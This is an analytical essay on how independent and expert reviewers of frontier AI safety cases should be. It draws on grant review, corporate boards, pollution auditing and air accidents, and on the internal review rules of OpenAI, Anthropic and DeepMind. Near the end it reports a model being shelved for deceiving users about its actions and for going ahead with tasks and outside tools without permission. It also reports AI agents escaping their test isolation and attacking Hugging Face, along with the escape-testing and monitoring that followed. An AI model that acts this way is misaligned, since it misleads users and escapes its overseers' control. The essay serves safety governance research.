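The fourth and fifth rows show the two effects of the briefing separately. Correlation alone removes the benefit of the second reviewer, and inherited bias alone makes the average worse than the insider's own estimate. An executive would have trouble seeing either problem, because two reviewers who agree look more convincing than two who differ.

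Averaging the judgments of more people of the same kind reduces only scatter. Ten insiders with the same bias and otherwise independent errors would have a mean squared error of about 0.26, because averaging doesn't reduce the 0.25 that comes from bias. Two unbiased outsiders with independent errors would have a mean squared error of 0.32, slightly lower than the single insider's. But the shortage of qualified people makes it hard to find two such outsiders, let alone ten.

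An independent reviewer who knows too little can also make the estimate less accurate. If the outsider's standard deviation were above about 1.0 (errors of around a factor of ten), the plain average of the two estimates would be less accurate than the insider's alone, even with no shared bias. A decision-maker could give the outsider less weight, but would first need some idea of how unreliable the outsider was.

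### How to keep the second opinion separate

Neither model has a fixed trade-off between independence and expertise. A developer can give an outsider more access without gaining control over what the outsider publishes, and can protect an employee who reports problems without making the employee less knowledgeable. Some measures, such as replacing evaluators, increase one quality and reduce the other, but many of the models' numbers can improve separately.

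A second reviewer needs to make different errors from the first. Having a different employer helps, though an outsider who starts with the developer's presentation may adopt the assumption that most needs checking. But an outsider who refused all contact with the developer would lose the private warnings that raised the chance of catching a flaw to 0.77, and would go on misunderstanding the system.

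Changing the order of the review can help with this. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that reviewers first work alone to assess matters such as the routes to harm and the weight of the evidence, and only then compare views with one another and with the developer. For an AI safety case, the developer might provide the test records and access to the model at the start, but withhold its own estimate of the risk until the reviewers have recorded theirs. The reviewers could then question the staff, correct plain misunderstandings and explain any change of mind. The errors would still not be fully independent, since the developer chose which tests to run and may have supplied all the data. Charnock and colleagues recommend checking documents against what staff say and what the systems do, which should expose some of the errors caused by the developer's selection. They also suggest that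 colleagues who stay outside the company periodically review an embedded evaluator's findings.

### What the models leave out

The estimation model assumes that bias is unintentional. But a reviewer may bias an estimate deliberately, and combining estimates can then change what reviewers report. Suppose the insider wants the final figure to be 0.5 too low and expects the decision-maker to average the insider's estimate with an unbiased outsider's. The insider can aim one unit too low. The average then has the bias the insider wanted, and its mean squared error is about 0.43 instead of 0.25.

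An outsider can be biased too, perhaps because they want attention or firmly distrust the company. If the outsider's bias were +0.5, it would cancel the insider's −0.5, and the average would have an error of only 0.18. Setting a developer against a challenger, as in a trial, relies on this cancellation. It works this well only if the two biases are about equal in size, and the people involved are unlikely to know whether they are.

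Mean squared error also penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A company that overestimates a risk may delay a useful product, while one that underestimates it may release a model that kills people, so the insider's optimism may matter more than the 0.34 indicates. The detection model ignores false alarms. An outsider who reports 95 per cent of noticed flaws might also report many things that are not flaws, and managers may stop listening. Both models assume that the decision-maker uses what the reviewers provide, but an executive with two estimates can pick the more convenient one.

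The main limitation of this comparison is that nobody has measured how likely each reviewer is to notice or report an error in an AI safety case. Different probabilities could reverse the ranking of the two reviewers, and the probabilities would also vary among people within a safety team or an ethics board. A developer could roughly estimate the probability of noticing by planting known errors in a practice safety case and counting how many each reviewer found. The probability of reporting would be harder to measure, because an employee who suspects that an error is planted has nothing to lose by pointing it out.

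## Evidence from grant review, company boards, auditing and air accidents

The detection and estimation models use invented numbers. But economists have measured similar quantities in other kinds of review, and accident investigators have worked out how reviewers missed fatal flaws. None of this evidence is about AI, so its value depends on how closely each setting resembles an AI company.

### When close reviewers are worth their bias

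The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of working scientists to judge applications for biomedical research grants. A scientist from the applicant's own area can better judge a project's quality, but may also want the money to go to that area. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) asked which effect is larger.

An earlier draft by Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, explains the method. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure an application's quality, she counted how often other scientists cited the papers the applicant published on the same subject soon after the review. These papers appeared too early for the grant to have improved them. Li could also apply the measure to rejected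 applications, because NIH expects such strong preliminary results that many applicants have nearly finished the research when they apply, and publish it even without the grant.

Good scientists are cited more and therefore have more close reviewers, so simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would mislead. Li used the make-up of the committees to avoid this problem. Each committee has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups have similar qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Suppose two permanent members of a committee have cited applicant A, and one permanent and one temporary member have cited applicant B. If such applicants are equally good on average, any difference in their success comes from the influence of the close reviewers.

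Li found that each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. Close reviewers favoured their own area but were also better at picking out its best work. Li calculated that the quality of funded research would fall by 2 to 3 per cent if committees treated applicants with close reviewers like any others. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives around 3 per cent for the published version. In the article, Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

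So expertise helped at NIH, and the reviewers' lack of independence did less damage than their knowledge did good. But the margin is small, and a stronger bias could reverse it. Li's draft includes a model of how this happens. A committee gains a project's quality, Q, if it funds the project, and a fixed amount, U, if it spends the money elsewhere. A close reviewer gets an extra private benefit, B, whenever the committee funds a project in the reviewer's area, and therefore recommends a project if

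expected Q > U − B.

The committee should follow this advice as long as B is below a certain threshold. Above it, a recommendation carries so little information that the committee should ignore the reviewer and reject the project.

For example, suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a project must reach 70 to be worth funding, and that the close reviewer can see its quality exactly. With a bias of 20, the reviewer recommends everything above 50. The recommended projects have an average quality of 75, so the committee still gains by funding them. With a bias of 40, the reviewer recommends everything above 30, the average falls to 65, and the committee would do better to fund nothing. The threshold in this example is a bias of 30. Bias does considerable harm even below the threshold, since the reviewer with a bias of 20 recommends the same projects as an honest reviewer who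 can only tell the better half from the worse half.

An AI company's internal safety team probably has a larger B than an NIH reviewer, who doesn't work for the applicant or own shares in the project. The NIH reviewer's score is also averaged with the anonymous scores of several dozen other committee members, whereas a safety team may be the only group that examines a model closely. Li's result therefore can't show that a safety team's knowledge outweighs its bias. It is more useful for choosing among outsiders. A developer that insisted on neutrality and rejected every specialist with a professional stake in the field might get a worse review.

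The outcome measure also limits the comparison. NIH wants a good average across thousands of grants and can tolerate some failures, but safety reviewers have to find the one serious flaw. A reviewer who can identify research that others will cite may not be good at finding dangers.

Reviewers are sometimes harsher on work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers judged applicants more harshly when their own work was closer to the applicant's. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues likewise argue that a reviewer's scores depend systematically on the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's own expertise. Li also allows that a reviewer may be biased against a close applicant because they see the applicant as a competitor. A specialist who reviews a rival laboratory's safety case might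 be harsher for the same reason, so a developer shouldn't assume that it knows whether an expert's bias will help or hurt its case.

Bias may also do harm before any review begins. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect a biased decision may put less effort into their research and their applications. A developer's staff who expect approval whatever they submit would also have less reason to test a model thoroughly. Li's figure of 2 to 3 per cent leaves out this harm because it covers only the applications that people wrote.

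### When outsiders know too little

Company boards raise the opposite problem, because outside directors are more independent of the managers but know less about the business. Economists long struggled to tell whether outside directors help. For instance, a company may appoint more of them because it is doing badly, which makes them look like the cause of its poor results.

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used a change in the law to get around this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the audit committees of US public companies to consist entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges soon required a majority of each board to be independent. Some companies already complied, while others had to bring in outsiders whether or not they needed them. Duchin and colleagues compared how the two groups performed afterwards.

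They expected the result to depend on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company. A 2007 draft by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, also called *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, measures this by how many financial analysts followed the company, how badly they predicted its earnings, and how much they disagreed with one another. If professional analysts can't predict a company's earnings, a part-time director will probably struggle to understand the company too. The draft covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36 per cent of them did not yet meet the audit committee rule.

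On average, adding outsiders had no clear effect, because gains at some companies offset losses at others. Where information was easy to obtain, raising the outsiders' share of the board by ten percentage points increased annual return on assets by 2.9 percentage points, or about $3 of income for every $100 of assets. Where information was hard to obtain, the same change reduced the return by 3.9 percentage points. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, rose by 19 per cent where information was easy to obtain and fell by 31 per cent where it was hard.

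In their equation, the effect of adding outsiders is β + γC, where C is the cost of information on a scale from 1 to 3, β is a constant and γ is negative. The draft's figures for return on assets imply that the effect reaches zero at a C of about 1.85, just below the middle of the scale. Adding outsiders would raise return on assets at companies below that point and lower it at companies above it, so the two groups would need opposite advice about their boards.

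The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. The average board had ten members, so a change of ten percentage points amounts to one director. According to the draft, that change raised stock returns by 88 per cent over five years at companies where information was easy to obtain, which seems too large an effect for one director. The method also assumes that failing to meet the rule in 2000 affected later performance only through the board, but companies that had resisted outside directors may have differed in other ways.

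Greater independence helped only where the new directors could learn enough about the company to use their independence. Frontier AI developers are probably among the harder companies for outsiders to learn about, since much of what matters about a model is secret, technical or unwritten. An ethics board that receives only a short briefing could easily make things worse, as some outside directors did.

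However, Duchin and colleagues measured harm in money, so if outside directors had stopped a profitable but dangerous product, the study would have counted that decision as a failure. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that uninformed outsiders make useful decisions, but it can't show that they make a company less safe. Directors also help choose a company's strategy, so a poorly informed director can do more damage than a reviewer who only checks someone else's argument.

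Companies can also make it easier for outsiders to get information. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong and his co-authors found signs that companies can become more transparent to suit what a new board needs to know. An AI developer has even more control over what outsiders learn, because it decides whether its reviewers see the test records or only a summary of them. If outside reviewers don't understand its models, the developer could fix much of the problem itself by giving them more information.

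The definition of independence may also be too loose. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, notes that eleven of the fourteen directors of Enron, the energy company, counted as independent when it collapsed. He also describes a study of large US companies by Hwang and Kim. Directors who had no financial or family ties to the chief executive but had a similar background, such as the same university, military service or home region, were worse at monitoring the chief executive than directors with less in common. Frontier AI safety is a small field in which many people have studied or worked together, so a rule that covers only financial ties would probably miss some of the ties that matter.

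### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were supposed to be independent, but the factories they inspected chose and paid them. An auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the factory as a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator.

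Their two-year experiment covered 473 industrial plants. About half continued under the old rules. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was well above it. Under the new rules, they were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so they already had the expertise they needed. Under the old rules, they lacked independence from the plants, and there was no real chance that someone would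 discover a false reading.

The experiment comes closer to proof than the studies of NIH and company boards, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But they introduced several changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might have achieved little if nobody had checked their readings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pooled funding alone would work for AI evaluators.

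Some of the work in reviewing an AI safety case is like measuring smoke from a factory, in that a second team can repeat the measurement. If a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises, another team with the same model, tools and exercises can run them again. A language model's results vary between attempts, so the second team might get 10 or 15, but a score of 40 would need an explanation. Developers could adopt random checks of this kind now, and the Gujarat result suggests that evaluators would take more care if they expected one.

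Other parts of the work can't be checked by taking a second reading. A reviewer has to judge whether 12 out of 100 shows that the model can't seriously help an attacker, and a second reviewer who disagrees hasn't proved the first one wrong. Paying reviewers for accuracy could backfire here if "accurate" meant agreeing with the second reviewer, because a reviewer with an unusual but correct worry would lose money by raising it.

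### The adviser who did not read the reports

The Gujarat auditors depended on the people they audited. In the Nimrod case, the reviewer was formally separate from the manufacturer, but the review still failed.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), written for the British government by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, found that escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct and ignited. The fuel and the duct had been dangerously close together for decades.

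BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the crash. Haddon-Cave considered it the best chance anyone had had to find the flaw, but he found that it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", yet it gave the ministry the impression that the job was complete.

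QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It had its own managers and had not written the safety case. The Ministry's project team had hired it, so it did not rely on BAE Systems for its fee. Haddon-Cave nevertheless found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, and that it supported the project team in signing off the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports or otherwise checking the work properly.

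A lack of expertise or access can't explain much of this, because QinetiQ was technically capable and had the opportunity to examine the reports but didn't take it. It failed mainly by giving the job too little time and attention. Independence also failed, though less obviously, because QinetiQ was independent of the author but not of the customer. Haddon-Cave thought it too willing to go along with a project team that wanted the work finished. An AI company's reviewers might be in the same position if they answered to an executive who had already announced a release date.

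A reviewer could also have seen that the work was unfinished without understanding fuel systems, by counting the unresolved hazards on the list. The equivalent for an AI safety case might be to choose ten claims at random and trace each one to its evidence. A generalist could do this in a few days, and would at least discover whether the evidence existed. To discourage reviewers from signing what they have not read, a developer could require them to list the documents they examined and the tests they repeated, and publish the list with the verdict.

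Haddon-Cave described a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork confirming what everybody already believed. AI developers have much shorter records, but they may be tempted to reason the same way after several releases without a disaster. That reasoning is weaker in their case because a new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

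Of the five cases here, Nimrod applies most directly to AI because it involved an actual safety case with an author, a customer and a reviewer. It shows only that hiring a separate organisation does not ensure that anyone examines the safety case closely, and that a reader of the final document may have no way to tell whether anyone did.

### Experts under the company's pressure

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work.

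US law allows this because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and because the manufacturer's staff know the design best. Selected Boeing employees checked on the FAA's behalf that parts of the aircraft met the agency's rules. The FAA gained their expertise, but they were less independent than FAA staff would have been, because they remained on Boeing's payroll and reported to Boeing's managers. Bank examiners may also work inside the company they examine, but the regulator employs them.

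The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences if they reported it. The committee also described a simulator test, years before the crashes, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

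Boeing's experts were like the insider in the detection model, who often notices a flaw but may not report it. They needed a way to report problems to the FAA without risking their careers.

The FAA, by contrast, was independent of Boeing's management and could refuse certification, but it knew too little about MCAS to use that power well. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA specialists who needed to know about the change did not hear of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA's limited involvement had left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's work on MCAS was adequate. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees.

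Although the 737 MAX formally had two sets of reviewers with complementary strengths, the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which parts of the aircraft needed attention. It therefore did not examine the parts that the people at Boeing kept quiet about. An ethics board that learns about a model only from the safety team's presentation is in much the same position.

Boeing's situation resembled that of AI companies in some respects. Boeing was under pressure to match a new aircraft from Airbus, its main rival, as AI developers are under pressure to match one another's models. In both industries, the people who know the product best work for managers who want to sell it. Boeing's employees had some advantages over an AI company's safety team. They had detailed rules to check against and a formal duty to the FAA, which could keep the aircraft from flying. If pressure silenced them despite these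 protections, safety teams without them have more reason to worry. In 2020 Congress made it unlawful for aircraft manufacturers to interfere with employees who check compliance for the FAA.

But the inquiries can't show that delegating review to a company's staff usually fails, because they start from disasters. We can learn from them in great detail how a review can fail, but not how often it does. Manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades while air travel became much safer, and in that time they must have caught many flaws that never led to a crash or an inquiry. The Nimrod inquiry has the same limit, since nobody investigates a careless adviser whose aircraft happened to be sound.

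### Judging reviewers when accidents are rare

Li could check committees' decisions against later citations, and the engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney again. There is much less evidence for judging whether a reviewer of AI safety cases is any good. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If it was sunny on 95 per cent of the days for which a forecaster predicted sun, we can be 95 per cent confident in the next such prediction. The forecaster builds up this record within weeks. A reviewer who judges whether a model might cause a catastrophe may never have a comparable record, because completing one would require failures that we hope never happen.

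A run of successes provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 models and none causes a disaster. Even if each model had a 14 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of no disasters would still be about 5 per cent (0.86 to the 20th power). By the usual statistical standard, the record only just rules out a risk of 14 per cent per model, which is far higher than any developer would call safe. The calculation also assumes that the models are independent and equally risky, though later ones will probably be more capable.

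Smaller errors are easier to count. A developer can record how often a second team gets a different test result, how many claims lack evidence, and how often a released model does something the safety case ruled out. These counts would have exposed the problems in Gujarat and many of those in the Nimrod safety case. They would be less likely to expose an assumption everyone shares, such as the belief that hacking exercises predict real attacks.

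The lack of settled standards makes independence more valuable and harder to enforce. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to please a factory had to report a false number, which an engineer could later disprove. A reviewer who wants to please an AI developer can call weak evidence adequate without stating anything false, and random checks catch generous judgements less readily than false numbers. Until the field agrees on what counts as adequate evidence, a developer has to rely more on choosing reviewers who gain nothing from a favourable verdict, and on having them explain their reasoning in enough detail for others to dispute it.

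## Review by internal safety teams

The first people to review a frontier model are employees of the company that built it. They have the best access of any reviewers and the least independence, so the value of their review depends heavily on what they can demand, who can overrule them and what happens when one of them objects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules on this, but the level of detail varies widely.

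### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. For each danger, the company defines a High and a Critical level of capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development.

Staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. They also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. Together the two reports serve much of the purpose of a safety case. The framework does not specify which team writes them.

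Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or tests by an outside evaluator. If the automated scores stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the group may recommend no further action, so a badly designed test could end the review early. After reading the Safeguards Report, the group can recommend release, ask for further tests, or reject the safeguards and propose stricter conditions. It may consult independent experts but does not have to.

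The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

Any employee who thinks OpenAI is breaking the framework or applying it badly can complain under a separate policy, and the company promises to investigate. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, without highly sensitive details, so they can check whether leadership followed the advice. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to delay a release while it investigates a complaint.

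In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, still relies on the 2025 procedure for release decisions. Under it, OpenAI will also document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, much as the scope of a safety case should.

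The 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every release it covers, while OpenAI's November 2026 account uses the weaker "may". The change could simply reflect a larger number of reviews, since research models now need them too.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make its Responsible Scaling Policy work. Under the October 2024 edition of the policy, staff reported on what a model could do and, if it crossed a threshold, on the safeguards. The company sought comments on these reports from people inside and outside the company. The officer and the chief executive then decided together whether to go ahead. Before releasing a model, they had to send their decision and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the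 board.

The officer therefore had a share in the decision, whereas OpenAI's group only advises. Staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. The policy also called for protecting them from retaliation and letting them take complaints about the officer to the board. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post. He was probably one of the people with the most knowledge of the models, but also with the most money at stake in the company. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around its risk reports, so some of these duties may have changed.

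Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff develop safeguards for a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability and write a safety case for them. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company makes the model generally available. The framework's examples of such bodies are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Outsiders learn little about who sits on these councils, whether executives can overrule them, or where a researcher who disagrees with one can raise the objection.

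### Challenging a safety case from inside

All three companies ask their reviewers to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Barrett and colleagues also want challengers, who try to find flaws in the safety case. They recommend finding challengers both inside and outside the company, because a developer has blind spots about its own system. A company could build up this challenge in stages.

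An internal review process would start with a team of authors who together know the model, the risk and how to build a safety argument. If they debate the safety case as they write it, they may remove some mistakes before anyone reviews it.

The authors would next look for defeaters themselves. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist for safety cases that argue a model is too weak to help with cyberattacks. A checklist takes little effort to use and prompts a tired author to consider doubts they would otherwise miss. It works less well for doubts that nobody has had before, and the authors still want their argument to succeed.

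Employees who did not write the safety case would then try to break it. They can rerun the tests, read the discarded results and ask colleagues difficult questions. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it had an internal team review its sabotage risk report, which the team had not written. Managers would have to reward these challengers for finding serious flaws, or at least not punish them for delays. Challengers from outside the company would come last. Barrett and colleagues call them "safety-case red-teamers" and consider them necessary for a comprehensive and credible search for flaws.

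A thorough search will turn up more doubts, or defeaters, than a company can resolve at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

The ranking has a weakness that a small example with invented numbers brings out. Suppose the challengers suspect that the testing software cut off the model's answers too early. They think this 30 per cent likely, it would lower confidence in the safety case by 20 percentage points, and an engineer could check it in two days. They also suspect that the exercises do not predict real attacks. They think this 40 per cent likely, it would lower confidence by 50 points, and checking it would take 60 days. One simple way to combine the numbers is to calculate the expected loss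 of confidence that each day's work addresses:

- Testing software: 0.3 × 20 / 2 = 3 points per day.
- Choice of exercises: 0.4 × 50 / 60 ≈ 0.33 points per day.

The company should check the software first, but the doubt about the exercises has an expected loss of 20 points, compared with 6 for the software. If the release is three weeks away, an efficient team will settle the small doubt and several others like it, and leave the large one open. The executive should therefore see the remaining doubts and their sizes, as well as the number resolved.

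The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Members of an internal team may drift towards the most senior person's number. The Delphi method avoids some of this by having experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasoning and then revise. Barrett and colleagues tried it with language models in place of the experts. They argue that this makes the results easier to reproduce and the reasoning easier to see than with human experts, though they say the approach deserves further investigation. If a developer used its own models for this, they might share the flaws of the model under review.

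### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Insiders can test versions of a model that the public never sees. OpenAI aims to run its dangerous-capability tests on a version that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker might find ways around the refusals. An outsider with the public version would first have to get past the refusals, and might mistake one for a lack of ability.

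Internal safety teams can also work fast. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case needed three months for one round of comments. However, it takes less evidence to warn that a model might be dangerous than to conclude that it is safe, so a company that can do the first quickly may not be able to do the second as quickly.

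Insiders can change the system they review. After the Astra tests, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on the model and kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to safer environments. Staff can also retrain a model, restrict who uses it or add a monitor, and then test it again the same week. An outsider who reviews a finished safety case can recommend such changes but can't make them. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can deal with a defeater by modifying the system, the safety case or both. Rewriting the safety case usually takes less work, so a reviewer should check that a change in the text reflects a change in the model or at least some new evidence.

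### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to a report by Maxwell Zeff of the *Wall Street Journal* quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority, going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

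This is good evidence that insiders can stop a release. The company found the problem before any customer had the model, and could return it to training instead of just adding a warning. The decision also had a competitive downside, since thezvi thought Anthropic's newest model already had a clear edge.

But it was a fairly easy case for an internal team. The testers could compare the model with its predecessor, and a decline is easier to spot and to explain to an executive than a danger that both models share. Safety and commercial interest also favored the same decision. Customers already had a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier, and a model that misreports its own actions is a bad product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

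The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is weak evidence of what would happen in a harder case, where the safety team suspects a rare but catastrophic fault in a model that customers love and that would bring in billions of dollars. OpenAI also chose to make the decision public. A company has much less reason to announce that its leaders overruled the safety team, so outsiders can't estimate how often safety teams prevail from the decisions that companies announce.

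### Who the reviewers answer to

At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them. A member who objects to too many releases can therefore lose their seat without being dismissed. Regular turnover brings in people with a fresh view, but it also lets leadership choose new members who are less likely to object. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs to make, so one appointee could decide the recommendation of a divided group.

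The chief executive or a designated person decides whether to release the model and how much funding, staff and computing power the safety work gets. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, internal review under this arrangement would not qualify for the highest degree of independence.

Owning shares in the company can influence a reviewer even if no manager applies pressure, and so can competition. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protections. The company must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but the people who judge whether OpenAI has met them work for OpenAI, which would benefit from a favourable judgement.

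Shared assumptions may be the hardest problem to fix, because they can weaken a review even when nobody acts out of greed or fear. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, and later judges reports that rely on them. If the group overlooked a way a model could cause such harm, the report will probably omit it too, and the group would be judging the report against the same incomplete threat model.

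In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone, and it now monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Colleagues who use the same test environments every day easily come to share the safety case writers' belief that the isolation will hold, so trying to break it is a better check than asking those colleagues whether they feel confident.

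Leadership's power to overrule its safety reviewers has a legitimate purpose. Somebody has to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and if a safety group could block any release, it might become too cautious, or executives might stop sharing information with it. But outsiders cannot see how leadership uses this power. OpenAI has already promised to document the safety group's decisions and reasons, so it could publish how often leadership departed from the group's advice without revealing anything dangerous about a model.

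### How outsiders grade the rules

Most of what the public knows about internal review comes from the companies' own safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each score.

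| | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best practice found at any of them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The gap between typical and best practice was widest for governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge and oversight. That is encouraging in one respect, because a company can appoint a risk officer without new scientific research, by copying the arrangement at a competitor or a bank.

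Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had an executive dedicated to risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. An employee who wants to object needs to know what the company has committed to and who decides, because it is hard to accuse anyone of breaking a vague rule.

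Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. An internal team that tests only for the dangers on an approved list can miss a serious one that isn't on it, even if the team works carefully.

The grades measure documented commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match a company's practice. They also acknowledge that they graded whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that the scoring involved judgement. A company would score well for a document that nobody follows and badly for an excellent review it never documented. The grades also date from 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic began changing their rules. They are a reasonable guide to what an outsider could hold a company to at that time, but a poor guide to how many flaws its safety team catches.

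Laws that refer to these frameworks could give internal reviewers more influence. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a safety team can object on legal as well as moral grounds. The same law also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. A common standard would make that harder. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

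### Reviewing a model while it trains

Decisions about training, as well as release, now need a reviewer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning, which do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI groups the guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation, and is still developing a framework to turn them into rules.

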